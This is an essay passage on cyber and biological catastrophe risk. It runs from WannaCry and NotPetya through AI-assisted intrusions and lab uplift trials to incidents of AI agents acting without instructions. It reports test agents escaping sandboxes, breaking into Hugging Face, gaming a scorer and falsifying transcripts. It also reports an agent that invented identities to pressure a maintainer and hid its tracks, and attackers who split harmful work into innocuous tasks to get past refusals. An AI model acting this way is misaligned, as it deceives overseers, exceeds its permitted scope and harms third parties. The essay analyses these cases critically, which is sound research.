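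People altered WannaCry within days. Researchers found versions that looked up a different domain name or none at all, and other attackers tried to knock Hutchins's domain offline by flooding it with traffic. Researchers registered the new names, but a variant still stopped production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in August 2018.

### NotPetya and the damage outside Ukraine

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017 through MeDoc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. It demanded $300 from each victim, but its real purpose was to destroy data, as Johansmeyer explains in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*. NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and reused passwords it found on infected machines, so it could also spread to computers where the flaw had been patched. InsideHook quotes Craig Williams of the security firm Cisco Talos, who called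 it the fastest-spreading malicious program his team had seen.

NotPetya soon spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of companies that did business there. It reached more than 60 countries, and its victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". According to Fortune (2018), Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had suffered too. That is a weak defence, because a reckless attacker may well hit their own side. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

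The usual estimate of the worldwide cost, $10 billion, came from the White House. Researchers at the RAND Corporation gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. For Ukraine alone, Johansmeyer accepts at most $560 million, which he traces to a finance minister's "boldest assumption" that the country had lost 0.5% of its national income. That is about 6% of the $10 billion estimate. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), however, reports that the security company ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine. Both shares could be roughly right if ESET was counting infected computers, since one paralysed shipping company can lose more money than thousands of small firms.

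If the aim was to hurt Ukraine, most of the financial loss fell on bystanders. NotPetya probably did far more harm than its makers needed, unlike Aum's attacks, which did far less than Asahara wanted. Even an analyst who had worked out the attackers' purpose would have underestimated the damage, because it depended on which networks were connected to an infected office in Ukraine. If an attacker can't control his weapon, his limited aims are therefore less reassuring than the National Research Council's models imply.

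### Copying, adapting and choosing goals

WannaCry and NotPetya were self-spreading only in the sense that they made working copies of themselves on other machines. People changed the method when a defence blocked it, and they decided whom to harm and what to gain by it.

| Case | What copied itself | What adapted to the defence | Who chose the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 influenza | The virus | The virus, by natural selection | Nobody, if the release was an accident |
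| 11 September 2001 | Nothing | Al-Qaeda's planners | Al-Qaeda's leaders |
| WannaCry | The program | People who rewrote it | North Korea's government, according to the US |
| NotPetya | The program | Its programmers | Russia's military, according to the US and Britain |

WannaCry and NotPetya were weapons that human adversaries designed and released. Neither worm was itself an adversary in the sense of adversarial optimization, which requires adaptation by an agent with its own aims.

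WannaCry could not adapt, which helped the defenders. It spread at the speed of a computer network but changed only as fast as its human authors could rewrite it, so a countermeasure that worked on one copy worked on all of them. But a program can do great harm without adapting. NotPetya wrecked entire company networks before anyone outside them could respond. In 2017 the work of adapting these attacks fell to people. Other arrangements are now possible, because people run cyber attacks with AI and AI agents have begun some attacks without being told to.

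### How heavy the tail is

In *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found that American data breaches had not become larger or more frequent over a decade, contrary to common belief. They analysed 2,253 breaches made public between 2005 and September 2015. The number of records exposed per breach fitted a log-normal curve, which has a heavy tail but a thinner one than a power law. A typical malicious breach exposed about 3,100 records, while the largest exposed 130 million.

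Alarming reports had compared one year with the next, which is misleading when a few huge breaches dominate the total. One company reported a rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013 that was still 282% after a correction. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a model with no trend, the total rose by at least that much in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

The model did less well at forecasting. It gave a 25.7% chance of at least one breach of 80 million records or more in the three years to September 2018. In that time both Yahoo and Equifax disclosed larger ones. If such breaches occurred independently at the model's rate, the chance of two or more would have been only about 4%. Either the fitted curve underestimated the chance of very large breaches, or the pattern of breaches had changed since the model was fitted.

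Attackers and defenders could also both have adapted hard for ten years and left the totals unchanged. In *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, Schneier quotes the researchers' suggestion that the Red Queen hypothesis might explain the flat trend. In biology, the hypothesis is that competing species must keep evolving just to hold their position.

Financial losses show a similar pattern. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of events cost more than $10 million, 1.4% more than $100 million and 0.17% more than $1 billion. Events above $100 million are therefore 3.6 times rarer than events above $10 million, and events above $1 billion are 8 times rarer again. A power law would give the same factor at both steps, so the distribution is closer to log-normal, although very few events are large enough to show this.

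A power law remains possible for incidents that hit many organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find more than 150 such incidents in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims were available from each year, because insurance payouts don't show the full loss. The fitted exponent was 1.74, so incidents at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. For terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard's exponent of 2.4 means that attacks at least ten times as large are about 25 times rarer.

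Henderson and colleagues estimate that an incident 100 times the size of the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion. Both estimates are highly uncertain. Across 10,000 resamples of the data, the standard deviation of the waiting time was 621 years, three times the average. A log-normal curve, which would make such an incident rarer, fitted slightly but not significantly better than the power law. The cost estimate also depends on the assumption that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims.

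Some studies find tails so heavy that the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the measured average never settles as more events are recorded. This happens when the exponent for losses of at least a given size is below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports values of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, but also about 0.9 for one insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some fire losses. Here too, a heavy tail is not evidence of an intelligent attacker.

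The largest cyber losses may have fallen over time. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) lists 24 catastrophes since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and finds that 82% of the losses came before 2005. He puts two early email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at about $73 billion each, compared with $13 billion for NotPetya and $5.2 billion for WannaCry. He admits that many estimates come from popular articles with no stated method. He also relied heavily on mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear. If its figures are too high, both the decline and the worst case are smaller than they look. Johansmeyer works as a reinsurance broker, according to his slides for *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

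The one large accident on his list happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. He puts the cost at $1.7 billion, more than for any attack after 2017. NotPetya cost several times as much, so the worst attack was worse than the worst accident, as in aviation.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives a reason to distrust all records of past attacks. Most past attackers wanted money, and people who live off a system have little reason to destroy it. Suppose an attacker able and willing to wreck the financial system appears in one year out of a hundred, and thieves do less harm in all the others. The worst 1% of years are then the ones in which that attacker appears, and no amount of data about thieves helps to estimate the damage. The 2026 paper proves a general version of this, but the proof assumes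 that such an attacker exists. NotPetya is partial evidence that one does, since its makers wanted to destroy computers, though apparently not the whole world's.

### Why the victims could recover

Software is easier to restore than buildings. Johansmeyer contrasts cyber attacks with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places that workers had to reach and repair one by one. A software company can write a patch once and send it to everyone, so defenders, like attackers, benefit from software being easy to copy. On the weekend of the WannaCry outbreak, Microsoft even issued a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014. But a patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and it doesn't bring back lost files.

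Backups can do that, but Maersk almost lacked the one it needed most. According to Wired magazine's description of the recovery, quoted in *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), the company had copies of almost all its servers from three to seven days before the attack, but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that recorded who could use which systems. The controllers copied their data to one another, so losing a few would not have mattered, but NotPetya destroyed nearly all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*, and Maersk used it to rebuild its network.

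Diversity among systems limited the damage elsewhere. Both worms attacked Windows, so they did not infect most phones, Apple computers or the many internet servers that run Linux. People whose office computers had stopped working could still call each other and download repairs. The 150 controllers had no such variety, and only an accident had made one of them different.

Few people have died from cyber attacks. In 2025 a London hospital trust acknowledged that a delayed blood test during a ransomware attack the year before had contributed to a patient's death, so the statement in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* that no cyber attack has ever killed anyone is no longer true. Deaths like this one are easy to miss because the patient dies of an illness. Attacks on electricity could kill more people, but they have so far caused only a few blackouts, which Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights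 Out*, finds were milder and easier to fix than people had feared.

Maersk's engineers also had an easier job because NotPetya did nothing to hinder their repairs beyond repeating what it had already done. Human intruders are less predictable, and ransomware gangs now routinely look for a victim's backups and delete them before encrypting other data.

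## AI used by human attackers

Each time defenders blocked WannaCry, a person had to rewrite it before it could spread again. By 2025 attackers could hand much of that kind of work to an AI system, while still choosing the victims themselves.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its model, Claude, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

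The operators entered a target into a program they had built, which divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The program passed them to several copies of Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download.

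People made the group's major decisions, approving the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack on it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

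The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Aum's lieutenants also exaggerated to Asahara, but testing a password is much faster than testing a nerve agent.

Outsiders doubted parts of this account. Security researchers including Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders recognise the same intruder. Others found it hard to believe that the attackers had got so much more out of Claude than ordinary users could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people in order to get openly available models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing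 "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

This speed proves that the work was automated, but ordinary network scanners have worked faster for decades, so it doesn't prove Anthropic's claim that the model was working by itself. The 80–90% figure describes only how the group divided its labour. A well-funded state group might have managed the same handful of intrusions without Claude, and nobody outside the group knows whether it would have. The claim that people picked the targets and a machine did most of the searching is more plausible, because later tests have shown that models can do such work alone.

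### Tests on simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was succeeding twice as often and had finished a second range, Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up by then. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos, it promised defenders a head start, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described that head start as disappearing faster than expected.

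Those two ranges were small and undefended. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

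| Range | Reported | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

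The researchers gave the models an objective and no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up let them reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. Zero Energy also had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. This matters because adversarial optimization is a search that continues as the defence changes, and nobody was changing this defence. The models can evidently search very well at a low price, but these tests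 are not evidence that they can beat an opponent who reacts. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that he saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a roughly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's estimate comes from a narrow set of self-contained tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more.

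### Giving skill to people who want to do harm

AI that supplies skill matters less to a state, which can hire hackers, than to someone who wants to kill many people and doesn't know how. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that mass destruction requires both ability and motive, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that an AI system could give the loner a virologist's ability by guiding them through the work over weeks or months, as technical support guides someone through fixing a computer.

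In Amodei's argument, AI raises the risk of attack both by giving more people the skill to make a plague and by giving it to people more willing to use it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million people have the skill and one in ten million of them would use it, so the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI gave the skill to a billion people who were ten times as likely to be willing, the expected number would be 1,000. Of that 10,000-fold increase, a factor of 1,000 comes from the larger number of skilled people, and only a factor of ten comes from their greater willingness compared with those who had the skill before. Amodei would therefore still have reason to worry if ability and motive were unrelated.

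Amodei thinks the best objection is that few violent people would bother. A biological attack takes months of patient work, may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and does not appeal to people who fantasise about military combat. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out. But he considers this flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 11 September hijackers were, and the motive only has to arise once.

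Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that militants of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some people with a motive to attack are therefore already using AI. But the militants wanted help with bombs, as one would expect if attackers use whatever method is easiest.

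### A laboratory trial with novices

Amodei wrote that by mid-2025, according to Anthropic's measurements, AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. A month after his essay, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial with models from the same period.

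In one study, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

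Hong and colleagues mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes Amodei's doubling but not his tripling, though Anthropic may have measured different tasks.

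The trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. They had planned for 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual completion rate, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but it does not rule out a useful amount of help.

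Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. This fits the lack of practical skill that hampered Aum. However, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and attributes part of the failure to bad advice. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials for the DNA task, 31 chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt. Twelve of the other 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60. The 29 may have been more able, so better advice might not have doubled the success rate. But the paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

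That is a reanalysis, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared yet. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, points out that such studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Exercises on a computer are quicker to run, and they show larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on some tasks. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, AI also substantially improved trained biologists' written plans, although none was fully workable.

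It's unclear how much laboratory skill an attacker needs. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so biosecurity officials shouldn't rely on inexperience to stop people. Trials of one task at a time could also understate the danger if small improvements multiply across steps. If a weak attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of completing a five-step chain, multiplying the chance of success at each step by 1.42 raises the overall chance to about one in 17,000. But Hong and colleagues saw no sign of such compounding. They estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, slightly lower than for a single typical task, perhaps because the same few capable people passed all three with or without AI.

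A large effect in the laboratory might also translate into a smaller effect on the world. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial showed AI making novices five times as successful. Doubling the experts' median estimate of 0.3% a year for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would give a risk of 0.6% a year, which is still small but implies a very large expected loss of life.

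### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They give the example of a persuasive email, where a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's because the difference lies in how the email is used. They would therefore put the main defences at points an attack must pass through whatever tool the attacker used, such as spam filters and web browsers in the case of a fraudulent email. They also expect defenders to gain from AI, for instance by using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

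GTG-1002 fits their diagnosis well, because Claude carried out tasks that looked harmless individually for people who lied about their purpose. But Anthropic, not the victims, ended the group's use of Claude by spotting a pattern of activity and banning the accounts over ten days. A company that provides an attacker's main tool as a service can monitor its use and cut off access, which a seller of chemicals can't do after delivery.

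This protection disappears if attackers can download a model and run it on their own machines. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the RAND Corporation, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found such models comparable in ability to the leading ones, and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. She adds that information is only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. Her team's strategy is to limit access to dangerous information, keep genetic material away from attackers, watch for early signs of misuse, and prepare to respond to an attack and identify the culprit. Most of these measures are downstream of the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want.

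Amodei also supports downstream measures to complement safeguards on models. He cites a test in which 36 of 38 synthetic DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he complained that no federal rule required American suppliers to check orders. The United States has since imposed new rules on such orders, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up a laboratory that uses AI to speed up vaccine research and prevent biological misuse, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

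### When both sides have better tools

If AI helps both attackers and defenders, the result depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker gains from a change in technology compared with a defender. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled land invasions and attacks on software. In both models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a few soldiers can't guard a long border, so even a small invading force can slip past them. Once the defenders can cover the whole border, the invaders can no longer find a gap.

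A simplified example shows why software might behave the same way. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker can use only those he finds and she misses. Each flaw is usable with probability p(1 − p), so the probability that he has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

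| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for everyone therefore make the program much less safe before they make it safe again. The attacker also benefits if the defender falls behind. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws while the defender still finds 10%, the attacker is almost certain to get in.

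Real defenders, like the hospitals hit by WannaCry, are slower than this one. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He acknowledges that little of his advice is new, and says the tools to protect against attacks that use AI already exist. If he is right, the danger for the next few years comes mainly from organisations that can't repair their systems as fast as attackers can find flaws.

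Biology seems less likely to reach the point where further investment favours the defender. Amodei notes that a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across a whole population, which is much slower than sending out a software patch. He therefore has more hope for defence in computing, where attacks are also much less likely to kill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in cyber conflict. The later cyber-range results don't answer that question, because AISI tested only the attacking side.

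### A larger version of the same problem

In all of these cases a person chose to do harm, as in the sarin and airliner attacks. The weak version of the argument from an optimizing adversary therefore applies to AI as it does to chemistry, and its fourth step is just as doubtful for AI. The threat of prison can still deter a hacker or would-be poisoner who has an AI adviser, and he still needs money and, for a biological attack, materials.

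But the critics can't dismiss the danger just because it is familiar. An AI system could give a group as isolated as Aum expert advice without any outsider learning of the group's plans. That would remove an obstacle that has protected the public from chemical and biological attacks, so the rarity of such attacks since 1995 would be a worse guide to the future. The laboratory trial suggests that AI had not removed this obstacle by 2025, but nobody has yet tested the newer models in the same way. AI already does much of the skilled work in computer intrusions. Yet GTG-1002 broke into only a few of its targets, and the machines that took over Zero Energy faced no active defender.

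So far, misuse of AI is mostly the ordinary dual-use problem with more capable attackers and faster attacks. But machines can now do the searching that only people could do in 2017, which is more than a change of scale. People still set the goal for GTG-1002, although AI agents have since attacked organisations that nobody told them to attack.

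## AI agents that attacked without being told to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use a computer and works until it finishes its task or exhausts its budget. OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork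 and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning a model writes as it works. The evidence for what an agent believed or wanted comes from what it wrote in these transcripts.

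### From impossible tasks to a break-in

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw in the program gives no access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

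The two reports differ on why the 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

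The agents were well organised. One with a large budget sent out roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. The agents posted what they learned for all the others to read, unlike Aum's lieutenants, who hid their failures from Asahara, and one coordinator specifically asked for negative results. But the agents also quarrelled and got in each other's way, and by 13 July they had still not found a general method of fooling the scorer.

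Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. These findings contradict an article in Fortune (2026), published in July before either report had appeared, which said that the AI did not know it was hacking. The article quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right that the agents had no wish to destroy anything.

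### Missed warnings and a lucky stop

Agents had been using the package store in forbidden ways since May, during training as well as testing.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
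| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI replaced the store and blocked the known routes |
| 7–9 July | Set up a new message board and found another way out | OpenAI had resumed testing |
| 10–11 July | Found exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face | |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment | |
| 13 July | The remaining agents lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
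| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, recognised the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Nobody knows why so many agents stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, because it seems unlikely that they all ran out of budget at once. The agents organising the attack had therefore already stopped when Hugging Face shut it out. Hugging Face still did better than OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and that it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the alerts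 that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The agents ran their own commands in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system. They took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also proposed a change to some private code, but it never went into use. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The break-in was serious but did far less damage than NotPetya.

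The events of early July matter most for the argument about adversaries, because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and the agents found others within days. WannaCry could not have done this unless a person rewrote it. Some of the adaptation probably happened in training, however. OpenAI reports that its research model was trained while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. Training had sometimes rewarded a model for accessing parts of a system it was not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs. To that extent, the process resembled the natural selection that let Ofria's simulated organisms get past his test. But the agents also reasoned about the obstacles they faced, which a virus can't do.

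The agents coped less well with Hugging Face's response. When their access failed on 13 July, one agent assumed the errors meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait, whereas a human intruder would probably have guessed that somebody had noticed the intrusion.

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain false entries. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Carlsmith's point that only a strategic agent can deliberately pass a test applies here in an unusual way, since these agents were trying to appear honest about their hacking rather than harmless.

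The outside investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not question the research model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flag it.

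### Pressure on a software maintainer

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to take over simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found.

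In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. It proposed a change to a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

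On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They have found no harm from the incident, but say that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because someone was vigilant. This agent came closer to adversarial optimization than the agents that waited outside Hugging Face, because it adapted to a particular person who was resisting it.

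The institute had made such behaviour easier by giving the agents internet access, so that they could download tools, and by switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the limits set for the agent. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

It is less clear what the agents knew they were forbidden to do. AISI says it had not specifically told them to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. OpenAI points out in its account of the tests that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Both accounts can be true, and a human security tester would understand that a list of permitted networks rules out attacking strangers' software. AISI can't yet say when the Mythos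 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of the exercise.

AISI used a simulation for its next study, which avoided the danger to bystanders. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that, in simulated attacks on software maintainers, Astra created fake identities and sometimes went ahead after asking for permission and not getting it.

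A simulation can't establish how likely Astra is to attack a real project, because a model that recognises a simulation has less reason to hold back. The comparison with earlier models is more informative and is awkward for OpenAI, which had presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, and it now warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

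### Three break-ins in Anthropic's records

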